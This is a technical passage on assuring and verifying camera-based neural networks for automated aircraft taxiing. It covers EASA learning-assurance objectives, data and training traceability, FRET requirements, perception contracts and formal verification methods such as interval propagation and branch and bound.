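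Aravantinos and Diehl consider a part with too many images too coarse and a part with too few too fine, but they give no numbers. They also let engineers adjust the breakdown after seeing the data. This is practical, since nobody knows the right level of detail in advance, but it lets a developer eliminate an empty bin by merging T7 and T8 into "low sun and rain". A reviewer should ask for earlier versions of the breakdown as well as the final one.

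### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA, the European regulator, has turned much of this chain into numbered objectives. It published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as non-binding guidance. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment, adds techniques such as reinforcement learning. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training.

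In conventional V-shaped development, engineers work down from system requirements to code, then back up through tests of ever larger parts of the system. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, extended this into a W for learned components. The first descent goes from requirements through data management and training preparation to training. The middle peak is the verification of the trained model. The second descent leads to implementation on the aircraft's computer. The last ascent goes back to the requirements through verification of the implemented model and an independent check of the data and learning steps. The middle peak matters for tracing because it separates mistakes made in training from those made while moving the trained model to another machine.

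These objectives from Issue 02 bear most directly on tracing up to the trained model:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain and trace them to the operational domain of the system |
| DA-04 | Set quality requirements for the data, including traceability from origin to final use |
| DM-01 | Identify data sources and collect data that match the domain |
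| DM-02-SL | Ensure that the labels meet the quality requirements |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Verify the data at every stage |
| LM-01, LM-02 | Describe the architecture and set the requirements for training, including the loss function and initial weights |
| LM-05 | Document the result of training |
| LM-07-SL | Provide evidence that the training process is reproducible |
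| LM-15 | Describe the resulting model |
| CM-01 | Control versions and changes of all these items |

Under DA-03, the component's domain includes conditions that matter only for the camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration. It may also be narrower than the whole system's domain, and an exclusion of T8 would appear in the component's domain.

For DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the space of operating conditions into boxes and counting the data points in each, as in the TaxiNet table. It also expects each dataset to be unambiguously traceable to its source data and every processing step to be reproducible. A reviewer of Julian and colleagues' small network could then take an 8-by-16-pixel image, find the original camera frame and repeat the cropping and averaging.

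EASA calls a dataset complete if it covers the domain, and representative if it follows the distribution of conditions in operation. A dataset with an equal number of images in every bin would be complete but hardly representative. EASA concedes that nobody can list all possible image backgrounds, and that assessing the completeness of an image dataset mostly needs extensive expert judgement.

A later objective, LM-16, is to confirm that verification is complete, and its suggested activities include evaluating performance over all pairs of domain parameters. The TaxiNet test set passes a simple version of this check because it has images with low sun and rain (T7), low sun and worn markings (T6), and rain and worn markings (T4). It has no images with all three. Testing by pairs keeps the number of cases manageable but would not reveal this missing combination. Under DM-08, the applicant should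 separately confirm that the test data cover the whole domain.

Some design decisions do not trace to any higher-level requirement. No aircraft requirement calls for a particular learning rate or an image of 128 pixels, for example. EASA treats such choices as derived requirements. Under DA-08, the applicant should pass them on to the system and safety engineers, and under DA-09, the applicant should provide evidence that they are valid and that someone has determined their effect on safety. Julian and colleagues, for instance, chose to keep the brightest pixels in each box, which makes sense if the markings are the brightest thing on the runway. Sunlight on a wet surface could break that assumption. A safety engineer may think of this glare even if the programmers see only a convenient way to shrink the image.

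### Records of trial and error

Engineers usually arrive at a final architecture by trial rather than calculation: they try a design, measure it and change it until the results stop improving. Aravantinos and Diehl propose to trace these decisions, which a reviewer can understand, unlike the weights. Engineers link each new version to the previous one, to the value of a single quality metric for both versions and to a reason for the change. If they later change the metric, they must check the whole sequence again. For TaxiNet, an entry might record that adding a fourth layer reduced the average offset error on the validation images from 0.40 m to 0.35 m.

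Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by submitting the last version of a network and claiming that it was a lucky first attempt. They consider requiring every project to start from a catalogue of simple networks and add, say, one layer at a time, but this rule would block useful designs that only improve after several additions. The development history may also contain trade secrets that a supplier does not want to show an aircraft manufacturer. The scheme also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas real projects keep collecting images.

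### Repeating the training run

The link between a weight file and its dataset is easiest to check if somebody can run the training again and get the same file. This requires the same data in the same order, the same random seeds, and the same software and hardware. Even then, the files may differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors perform many additions in parallel, in an order that may vary between runs, and a tiny difference early in training can grow over thousands of steps.

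The software also adds uncertainty. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, counted more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files in TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, as of April 2021. TensorFlow in turn relies on drivers whose makers do not publish the code. Some libraries search for the fastest way to perform an operation on each machine, so two machines may compute the same layer differently. Developers who rent cloud computers also have to establish what those machines executed.

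The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* uses a weaker definition of reproducibility: obtaining "exactly the same or similar results" from the same inputs, processes and tools. If retraining produces an identical file, this confirms the recorded origin of the weights. A second network with similar accuracy only suggests that the training procedure works, and it may fail on different images from the first. Developers therefore have to archive the approved weight file itself, because test results for one file do not automatically apply to its replacement.

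Repeated runs are still useful when they differ. Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is when, for example, the random starting weights change or some labels are wrong. If ten runs produce one good TaxiNet and nine poor ones, the good result depended heavily on chance, and the developers should find out why before relying on it.

### From the trained model to the deployed file

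The computer that trains a network is usually unsuitable for the aircraft. Cima and colleagues estimate that a camera-based object detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second can need about ten trillion operations a second and have about 100 million parameters. Graphics processors can deliver this, but their makers keep so much of the design secret that certification evidence is hard to obtain. Developers may therefore turn to custom chips, and the model has to go through several changes:

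1. Engineers remove the parts that only training needs, such as the calculation of weight updates.
2. They convert the model to a format that the target's software can read.
3. They may simplify it or store its numbers with fewer digits.
4. A compiler translates it into instructions for the target chip.

An error can enter at any step. Two frameworks may use the same name for operations that treat image edges differently or have different default settings. The converted file then lists the right layers and weights but produces different estimates than the original model.

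Quantisation, the use of fewer digits in the third step, changes the numbers deliberately. A common method replaces a value $x$ with an integer

$$Q(x) = \mathrm{round}(x/s) - z$$

where $s$ is the step size and $z$ shifts the range. Suppose all weights lie between −1 and 1 and the chip uses 8-bit integers. With $s = 1/127$ and $z = 0$, a weight of 0.30 becomes 38, which corresponds to 0.2992. No weight moves by more than 0.004, but the combined effect on the output depends on the image.

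Under EASA's LM-06, the applicant documents any optimisation that may alter the model's behaviour, including quantisation, and assesses its impact as part of training and validation. Changes during implementation should keep the behaviour within tolerances that the applicant sets under IMP-01. The applicant should also identify and validate each transformation (IMP-04) and verify that none has harmed the model's intended properties (IMP-06).

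The steering law can be used to choose a tolerance for differences between the trained and deployed versions of TaxiNet. If the deployed network always reports an offset 0.1 m different from the trained one, the aircraft settles 10 cm further to one side. A constant difference of 0.1° in heading adds about 6 cm, because the law weights a degree of heading 0.44/0.74 times as much as a metre of offset. Both shifts use up part of the 1.5 m. The version of TaxiNet that sorts positions into five ranges needs more care, because even a rounding difference can change the reported range near a boundary.

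Ideally, both versions would give identical outputs for every possible image. Cima and colleagues explain that this is hard to show because rounding differs between machines and nobody can be certain what the training computer calculated. Engineers can convert the deployed model back and compare it with the original, which can confirm that no layer or weight was lost, but not that the chip executes each operation as intended. They can also run the test set through both versions and compare the outputs, but a match on 2,000 images doesn't show that the outputs would match on any others. It may be easy to prove that some simplifications, such as replacing a fixed calculation with its result, leave the function unchanged. EASA expects that IMP-06 will need specific methods such as formal proof.

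The comparison matters less if the developers repeat the verification on the aircraft's own computer. IMP-07, which requires an assessment of the differences between the training and verification platforms, does not apply when developers fully verify the model's properties on that computer. The evidence then applies directly to the deployed file. This is the cleaner solution, but tests on flight hardware are slow, and proof tools often analyse an idealised network with exact arithmetic. Those proofs still depend on a sound link between the idealised network and the deployed file.

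Under IMP-05, engineers return to ordinary software assurance methods, such as those in DO-178C, to develop the program that evaluates the network. The model description from LM-15 specifies completely what the program must compute, much as a low-level requirement would. Programmers can trace a multiplication loop to a layer in that description.

### Origin and behaviour

A network could pass every check in this chain and still follow skid marks instead of the centreline. Its training data could fill every bin, its labels could be correct, its training could be repeatable and its deployed file could match the original. The second reviewer of Aravantinos and Diehl's paper raised this objection to the domain coverage model, arguing that it gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements.

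Reviewers therefore have to rely much more on evidence about behaviour than they do for handwritten code, where a trace leads to a formula they can judge. EASA's objectives reflect this. They include verifying the trained model against its requirements (LM-10), checking its stability and robustness (LM-12 and LM-13), and repeating requirements-based verification after integration (IMP-11). In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

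A test result also means little without a record of where the images came from. EASA wants the test set to share no data point with the training set, but separate video frames can be nearly identical. At 5 m/s, two frames taken 0.05 seconds apart show the runway from positions only 25 cm apart, and a random split may put one in each set. If the records identify the taxi run for each image, a reviewer can check that each run went entirely into one set. Without that check, a low test error may show only that the network works on views of the runway nearly identical to those it was trained on.

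## Turning a written requirement into a bound on perception error

To test or prove anything about a network's behaviour, engineers need a property that a program can check. Boeing's 1.5 m requirement is such a property for the aircraft, because anyone with an accurate record of its position can check a taxi run against it, but it does not help engineers check the network alone. A matching requirement for the network would be that it reports 2 m for every image of a runway taken from 2 m left of the centreline, which a program can check only if somebody defines which arrays of numbers are such images.

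### No formula for a runway

Julian and colleagues' small image format has 128 brightness values, each with 256 levels. That allows about $10^{308}$ images, nearly all of which look like noise. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception systems with simulators, describes the same difficulty for camera images in general: every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones.

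Defining an object by its parts doesn't solve the problem, because each part needs its own definition in pixels, which is no easier to write. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of a pedestrian, defined as something with legs, a torso, arms and a head. A runway defined by its edges and a dashed centreline has the same problem, since a worn dash, a skid mark and a strip of glare can all have similar brightness values.

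One workaround is to let another program supply the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces a logical description of a stop sign with a second network trained to recognise stop signs. An engineer can then try to prove that the network being verified outputs "decelerate" whenever the second network recognises a sign. CAMUS uses a simulator, so a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when someone places a pedestrian in the scene. These definitions are precise, but a proof built on them holds only for signs that the second network recognises or pedestrians as the simulator draws them. Someone still has to show that the definitions cover real signs and pedestrians.

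### Properties of the network and of the vehicle's path

Much of the research on neural network verification avoids defining the object at all. Its most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to a known image must not change the output much. For an image $x$, a network $f$ and tolerances $\delta$ and $\tau$, it reads

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \le \tau$$

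where the first norm is the largest change in any single pixel. For TaxiNet, an engineer might require that the estimated offset moves by no more than 0.2 m if no pixel changes by more than 2% of full brightness. This compares the network only with itself. A network that reports zero for every image is perfectly robust, so the property is useful only if the output for $x$ is also close to the true state.

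It also covers only inputs close to images that somebody has collected. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that specifications usually approximate the set of realistic inputs with small regions around each training example, because that set has no precise definition. A training set may contain hundreds of millions of examples, too many to write into a specification.

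This scheme handles changes of light and viewpoint poorly. If the camera moves 10 cm sideways, a pixel at the edge of a white marking can go from nearly black to nearly white. A value of $\delta$ large enough to allow this for every pixel would also allow almost any other image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, therefore describe the uncertainty as a geometric change. The property then covers only the images that can be produced by varying a few numbers, such as the camera's shift or rotation. A property for lighting can work the same way, with one number that scales the brightness of the whole image.

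Output limits are the easiest properties to state, but a network can stay within them while every estimate is wrong. An engineer could require that TaxiNet never report an offset greater than the width of the runway, or that an end-to-end network never command more rudder than the actuator can deliver. These properties can apply to every possible array of pixels, so nobody has to describe the realistic ones, but the analysis must then cover noise images too. According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), it is hard to get useful results from formal analysis of deep perception networks when the only restriction on the input is a range for each pixel.

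Temporal properties, such as Boeing's requirement, describe the vehicle's path instead of the network's output. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that a lane may be difficult to specify in pixel intensities, while the safety requirement for a lane-keeping system is fairly obvious. The control loop can also tolerate an occasional bad estimate, so a network that fails a robustness check may still steer safely.

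### A taxiing requirement in FRET

Engineers rarely write temporal logic by hand. NASA's Ames Research Center developed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, to translate a restricted form of English called FRETISH into logic. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a sentence in the current version has up to seven fields, of which the component, the word "shall" and the response are required.

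Suppose the written requirement is that the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline while automatic taxiing is on. In FRETISH it becomes:

> In auto_taxi mode the aircraft shall always satisfy cte >= -1.5 & cte <= 1.5

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In auto_taxi mode | The requirement applies whenever this mode is on |
| Condition | (empty) | No further event has to trigger it |
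| Component | the aircraft | The requirement belongs to the whole aircraft |
| Shall | shall | The sentence is binding |
| Probability | (empty) | No exceptions |
| Timing | always | At every moment within the scope |
| Response | satisfy cte >= -1.5 & cte <= 1.5 | The cross-track error is between −1.5 m and 1.5 m |

A simplified equivalent of the resulting formula is

$$\Box\,(\mathit{auto\_taxi} \rightarrow -1.5 \le \mathit{cte} \le 1.5)$$

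where the arrow means "implies". FRET also produces a version about the past, which replaces "at every moment from now on" with "at every moment so far". A program that watches the aircraft during operation needs this second version because it can't observe the future. If an engineer fills in the probability field, FRET uses a probabilistic logic instead.

Small differences in wording can change what a requirement means. If the engineer writes "when auto_taxi the aircraft shall always satisfy ...", FRET treats the mode as a trigger, so the limit applies from the moment the mode comes on and never ends. An aircraft whose crew switches the mode off and turns towards the gate would then violate the requirement. The timing "within 10 seconds" would express the first half of the weaker requirement that Fremont and colleagues used for aircraft starting far from the line, but an aircraft could satisfy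 it by crossing the centreline once and rolling off the other side. The engineer needs a second sentence requiring the aircraft to stay near the line. FRET has a simulator that helps engineers find such mistakes.

FRET can also check whether any system could meet a set of requirements, whatever its surroundings do. Katis, Mavridou and colleagues call this property realizability in *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (2022). If the crew is allowed to switch on automatic taxiing 8 m from the centreline, no controller can satisfy the requirement above, because the aircraft violates it in the first instant.

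The variable cte has to be the true cross-track error, since a check on the network's estimate would not detect perception errors. FRET doesn't derive a requirement for the network. Engineers can file a network requirement as the "child" of the aircraft requirement, but *Plenty to FRET About* notes that this link only organises the list and has no logical meaning. Engineers must show separately that the child is strict enough to guarantee the parent.

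### Perception contracts

A perception contract provides that argument. It is a bound on perception error within which the closed loop meets its requirement, and it usually depends on the vehicle's state. Most of the work on perception contracts comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the idea to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit.

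The proof starts with an invariant, a set $R$ of acceptable states that the vehicle never leaves if it starts inside and its perception is perfect. The contract assigns to each true state $s$ a set $M(s)$ of estimates that the network may report. Let $g$ be the control law and $F$ the vehicle's motion over one step. The contract must satisfy two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call conformance and correctness:

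- Conformance: for every state in $R$ and every condition in the declared domain, the network's estimate $\hat{s}$ lies in $M(s)$.
- Correctness: for every state $s$ in $R$ and every estimate $\hat{s}$ in $M(s)$, the next state $F(s, g(\hat{s}))$ is also in $R$.

Conformance and correctness together guarantee safety. The vehicle starts in $R$, conformance ensures that the contract allows the first estimate, and correctness keeps the vehicle in $R$ for the next step, where the same argument applies.

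Engineers can prove correctness from the control law and the equations of motion, without any images. Conformance is harder to establish. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) concede in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that nobody can prove it formally, because there is no formal specification of which images belong to which true state. They rely on testing instead, and the strength of that evidence has to be assessed statistically. Testers can at least use the contract to identify which errors matter.

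### Deriving an error budget

A simplified taxiing aircraft shows where such a bound comes from. Leave out heading and let $p$ be the sideways distance from the centreline. At each step the network reports $p + e$, where $e$ is the perception error, and the controller removes a fraction $k$ of the reported distance. Wind and bumps add a disturbance $w$:

$$p_{\text{next}} = p - k(p + e) + w = (1-k)\,p - k\,e + w$$

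The requirement is that $|p|$ never exceeds $B$. Assume that $k$ is between 0 and 1, that the error is never larger than $\varepsilon$ and that the disturbance is never larger than $d$. If the aircraft is currently within the limit, the worst case is that all three terms push in the same direction:

$$|p_{\text{next}}| \le (1-k)B + k\varepsilon + d$$

The aircraft stays within the limit if the right-hand side is at most $B$. Subtracting $(1-k)B$ from both sides gives $k\varepsilon + d \le kB$, and dividing by $k$ gives the budget:

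$$\varepsilon \le B - \frac{d}{k}$$

With $B$ = 3 m, $k$ = 0.2 and $d$ = 0.2 m, the disturbance accounts for 1 m of the limit, which leaves room for a network error of up to 2 m. If the aircraft is at 3 m and the network reports 1 m, the controller moves it back 0.2 m, the wind pushes it out 0.2 m, and it stays at 3 m. With an error of 2.5 m, the controller would move it back only 0.1 m, and it would end up at 3.1 m.

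A larger constant budget is therefore impossible. But the aircraft needs all this accuracy only at the edge. The same calculation for a particular position $p$ gives the range of harmless errors:

$$4p - 14 \;\le\; e \;\le\; 4p + 14$$

On the centreline, the network's estimate can be wrong by up to 14 m in either direction without violating the requirement. When the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline, the network may place it at most 2 m too close to the line, but up to 26 m too far out. A 26 m error would move the aircraft to the opposite limit in one step, which is acceptable only under this one requirement. Accounting for passengers would take a further requirement on sideways acceleration, which would narrow the range of allowed errors.

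The constant budget can now become a requirement for the network: in auto_taxi mode, the estimated offset shall always be within 2 m of the true offset. This bound traces to a higher-level requirement, unlike a choice such as the 128-pixel format, and the derivation justifies the link. For an end-to-end network, engineers could bound the command instead. In the example, the correction may differ from the ideal one, $kp$, by at most $k\varepsilon$ = 0.4 m per step.

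### Contracts learned from images

Real vehicles have headings, steering limits and networks with uneven errors, so researchers compute contracts with software. Hsieh and colleagues did this for a simulated electric car that follows a 4 m wide lane using LaneNet, a published lane-detection network. Their invariant was that a combined measure of offset and heading error never grows. The method has four steps:

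1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, use labelled images to fit a linear function that predicts the network's average estimate from the true state. This captures systematic errors.
3. Let an optimisation program find the estimate closest to that average that would make the tracking error grow.
4. Allow all estimates closer to the average than that one.

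This took less than five minutes for 40 cells and about 18 minutes for 160. Hsieh and colleagues then replaced LaneNet with the contract and verified the controller's C code. In parts of the state space, more than 90% of LaneNet's outputs on test images satisfied the contract. They consider the car safe there, but the proof holds only if every output complies. At 20 control steps a second, a 10% failure rate would mean about two violations a second. A violation may not cause an accident, since the contract is stricter than the lane limit, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after one.

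Astorga and colleagues replaced the round regions with decision trees, which can describe more complicated shapes. A learning program proposes a tree that includes all the safe estimates in the training data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree allows but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds it as a counterexample and tries again. For the lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 pairs of true and estimated states from simulated roads by day and at dawn. They also ran the older method for comparison. "Safe" cells are those in which every training estimate preserved the invariant.

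| Constant speed, 40 cells | Round regions | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a contract | 40 | 33 |
| Average time per cell | 5.3 s | 97.6 s |
| Safe training estimates included, safe cells | 94.7% | 99.98% |
| Safe training estimates included, other cells | 50.9% | 100% |
| Correct verdicts on new images, safe cells | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Correct verdicts on new images, other cells | 56.8% | 96.6% |

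The decision trees are much better in the difficult cells, but they take more time and leave a few cells without any contract. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the program found contracts for all 40 cells. For constant speed, according to the text, the program succeeded in all 30 safe cells, but the published table lists 26.

One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and already turning back. Errors count as positive if they make the car appear closer to the line, or turned more sharply towards it, than it is. If the offset error and the heading error add up to less than 0.163 (adding metres to radians), the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, about 7.6°. Larger sums, up to 0.415, are acceptable only under a further condition on position and heading. The contract therefore limits errors in the dangerous direction much more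 than errors in the other, as in the simplified aircraft. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, but a reviewer can at least verify one with a solver. In their work, the solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples because of rounding and approximations. Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract in those cases, and acknowledge that this isn't a proof.

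LaneNet often failed when the car was near the edge of the lane and pointing outwards, and the controller drove the car off the road. The contracts did not correct these failures. For cells where they occurred, the contract includes only the safe estimates, so it describes what a better network would have to achieve.

### Correcting estimates during operation

A contract starts from the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know while driving. Its inverse starts from the network's estimate and gives all the true states that could have produced it. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned such an inverse from data for a quadcopter's camera system. A controller using this inverse landed the quadcopter safely on a pad, while a baseline controller without it failed.

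Miao and colleagues use the inverse to correct the estimate. Their program computes the set of possible true states, picks the riskiest one within the invariant, and passes it to the controller as the corrected estimate. If the car ahead could be anywhere between 12 and 20 m away, the controller brakes as if it were 12 m away.

Miao and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the networks' uncorrected estimates, only the nine in clear weather did, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. With the correction, 33 of those 45 (73%) ended safely, and the car took on average only 2.8% longer to finish. The five other kinds of weather were deliberately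 severe fog and rain, so the 45 failures don't indicate how often the networks would fail in ordinary traffic.

In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set. Miao and colleagues had trained another neural network on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states to produce these sets. On test data, the sets contained the true state in 91.2% of cases, but the safety theorem requires 100%. The results also varied widely by controller, although all three controllers used the same perception networks. By a count of the published results, the correction made all 15 bad-weather scenarios safe with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third.

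This would be harder to apply to a runway centreline than to a following distance, because the theorem assumes that a command that is safe for the riskiest state is also safe for every less risky one. Braking for the nearest possible car meets this condition. But suppose the simplified aircraft could be anywhere from 2.9 m right of the centreline to 3 m left. The riskiest position is 3 m left, so the controller moves the aircraft 0.6 m to the right. If the aircraft was 2.9 m right, it is now 3.5 m right and outside the limit.

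### Contracts that no network can meet

The error budget can shrink to nothing. In the simplified aircraft, this depends on three numbers that have nothing to do with the network:

| Limit $B$ | Correction $k$ | Disturbance $d$ | Error budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m | 2 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.4 | 0.2 m | 1 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.2 | 0.3 m | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m | 0 |

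In the last two rows, only a perfect network would meet the limit, and more training images can't fix that. Engineers would have to change the controller, reduce the disturbance or renegotiate the limit. In the third row, a stronger correction doubles the error budget for a limit of 1.5 m. It also doubles the sideways movement caused by a single bad image, and it may make a real aircraft, which has a heading, swing across the line.

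Sometimes the invariant is stricter than the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues' rule that the tracking error must never grow is impossible to follow at the exact centre of the lane, where any perception error moves the car away. Their contracts therefore allowed almost no perception error there, which they regard as a minor problem because a centred car is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues removed most of the problem by letting the tracking error grow as long as it stays below a threshold, roughly 1 m from the centre. The number of cells in which all training estimates were safe rose from 22 to 30 out of 40, and the car still could not leave its lane.

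Another option is to reduce the operational design domain. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must end up within 3.6 m of its planned path. Their algorithm builds a contract from sampled images and checks whether the aircraft is certain to converge to the path. If not, the algorithm removes some environmental conditions and tries again. It found valid contracts for rendered images with varying light levels and sun angles, and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. The remaining domains had irregular shapes, which is a practical problem because a pilot can follow a rule against landing in snow more easily than one that permits certain combinations of brightness and sun angle.

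Engineers can also do without a hard bound on perception error. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats the environment as an unknown probability distribution, so its result is a probability of meeting the temporal property. This approach suits networks that make large errors only rarely, but the requirement must then state what probability of failure is acceptable.

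### Requirements that were incomplete from the start

All of this assumes that the written requirement is right. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes how much work getting requirements right can take, even without a neural network. An industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English for an aircraft engine controller, along with 20 test cases. The researchers translated the requirements into FRETISH and met the partner every month for ten months to review the translations and clear up ambiguities.

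Perception adds a further gap. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the behaviour people intend from what they specify and what they implement. Much of a trained network's specification is only implicit in its data, so an intention that nobody wrote down may also be missing from the images. Checking the network against a contract won't reveal this omission, because engineers derive the contract from the written requirements.

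For example, if the requirement doesn't mention crosswind, an engineer may measure the disturbance on calm days as $d$ = 0.2 m and give the network an error budget of 2 m. If gusts push the aircraft 0.4 m per step, the correct budget is 1 m. The network could then stay within its 2 m budget on every image while the aircraft goes beyond the 3 m limit, because the wind assumption was wrong.

Other omissions leave the contract undefined in some situations. It compares an estimated offset with the true one, so it needs a centreline to measure from. Where two painted lines cross at a taxiway junction, or where snow hides the paint, the engineers must first decide which line counts and whether the network should report a position at all.

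## Proving properties of a fixed network

A perception contract specifies how large the network's error may be, and engineers still have to show that the network stays within that limit. A test checks one image at a time, while a verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every image in a set at once, even if the set is infinite. Because the weights are fixed, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, and the verifier can analyse it without anyone knowing what the weights mean.

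### The question put to a verifier

Engineers give the verifier a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of permitted outputs $Y$, and ask whether

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For the small TaxiNet network, $X$ might contain every version of one stored image in which no brightness value has changed by more than 2% of full brightness. If the aircraft was 2 m left of the centreline when the camera took the image, and the error budget is 2 m, $Y$ contains all estimates from 0 to 4 m left.

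The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A "false" result normally comes with a counterexample, an input whose output lies outside $Y$, which engineers can check by running the network. A "true" result is harder to check. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. An incomplete verifier wastes time on properties it can't settle, but an unsound one can lead engineers to approve a network that violates its requirement.

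### Interval propagation

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the main methods:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that $y$ is at least −0.5. Interval propagation computes the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer:

1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2.
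2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1.
3. The output is the first unit minus the second, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The interval [−1, 2] includes values below −0.5, so the proof fails, but the property may still be true. An output of −1 would require the first unit to be 0, which happens only if both inputs are 0, and the second to be 1, which happens only if $x_1$ is 1. Interval propagation treats the two units as independent although they share their inputs. The method is sound and fast, but in a deep network this loss of precision builds up from layer to layer.

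### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps formulas in terms of the inputs instead of two numbers per unit. The difficulty is the bend in the ReLU function at zero. If the sum $z$ going into a unit can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, two straight lines enclose the output:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. The region between the lines contains everything the unit can output, along with some values it can't, so a bound derived this way is sound but may be loose.

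In the example, the first sum is never negative, so the first unit simply outputs $x_1 + x_2$. The second has $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so it outputs at most $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. Therefore

$$y \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{3x_2}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{2}$$

This proves the property, but with no margin. Relaxation alone could not prove the stricter requirement that $y$ is at least −0.1, even though that requirement also holds.

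Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, roughly indicate how much relaxation can prove on its own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation once. In the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, while the winning tool, which also uses linear relaxation but then splits the problem, proved 1,982.

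### Branch and bound

Splitting makes the bounds tighter because each part of the problem contains less uncertainty. Branch and bound repeats these steps:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the whole input set.
2. If the bounds prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
4. Split the problem in two, for example by assuming that a certain unit is active in one part and inactive in the other.
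5. Treat each part in the same way, and discard the parts in which the property is proved.

In the example, only the second unit can be either active or inactive, depending on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If the difference is positive or zero, the output is

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$$

If the second unit's input is negative, the unit outputs zero and $y = x_1 + x_2$. Neither expression can be negative, so both the property and the stricter version hold. The first part also shows why verifiers combine splitting with formulas. Plain intervals don't cancel $x_1$, so they would still give [−1, 2] for that part.

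Verifiers can also split the input ranges. Halving each range gives four smaller squares, and interval propagation yields a lower bound of −0.5 on two of them and 0.5 on the other two. This proves the original property without any formulas. Splitting works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of each of TaxiNet's 128 brightness values would create about $3 \times 10^{38}$ parts.

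Once every ReLU unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, and a solver can determine exactly whether the property holds for that combination. The number of combinations is finite, so branch and bound is complete given exact arithmetic and unlimited time.

### Why the exact problem is hard

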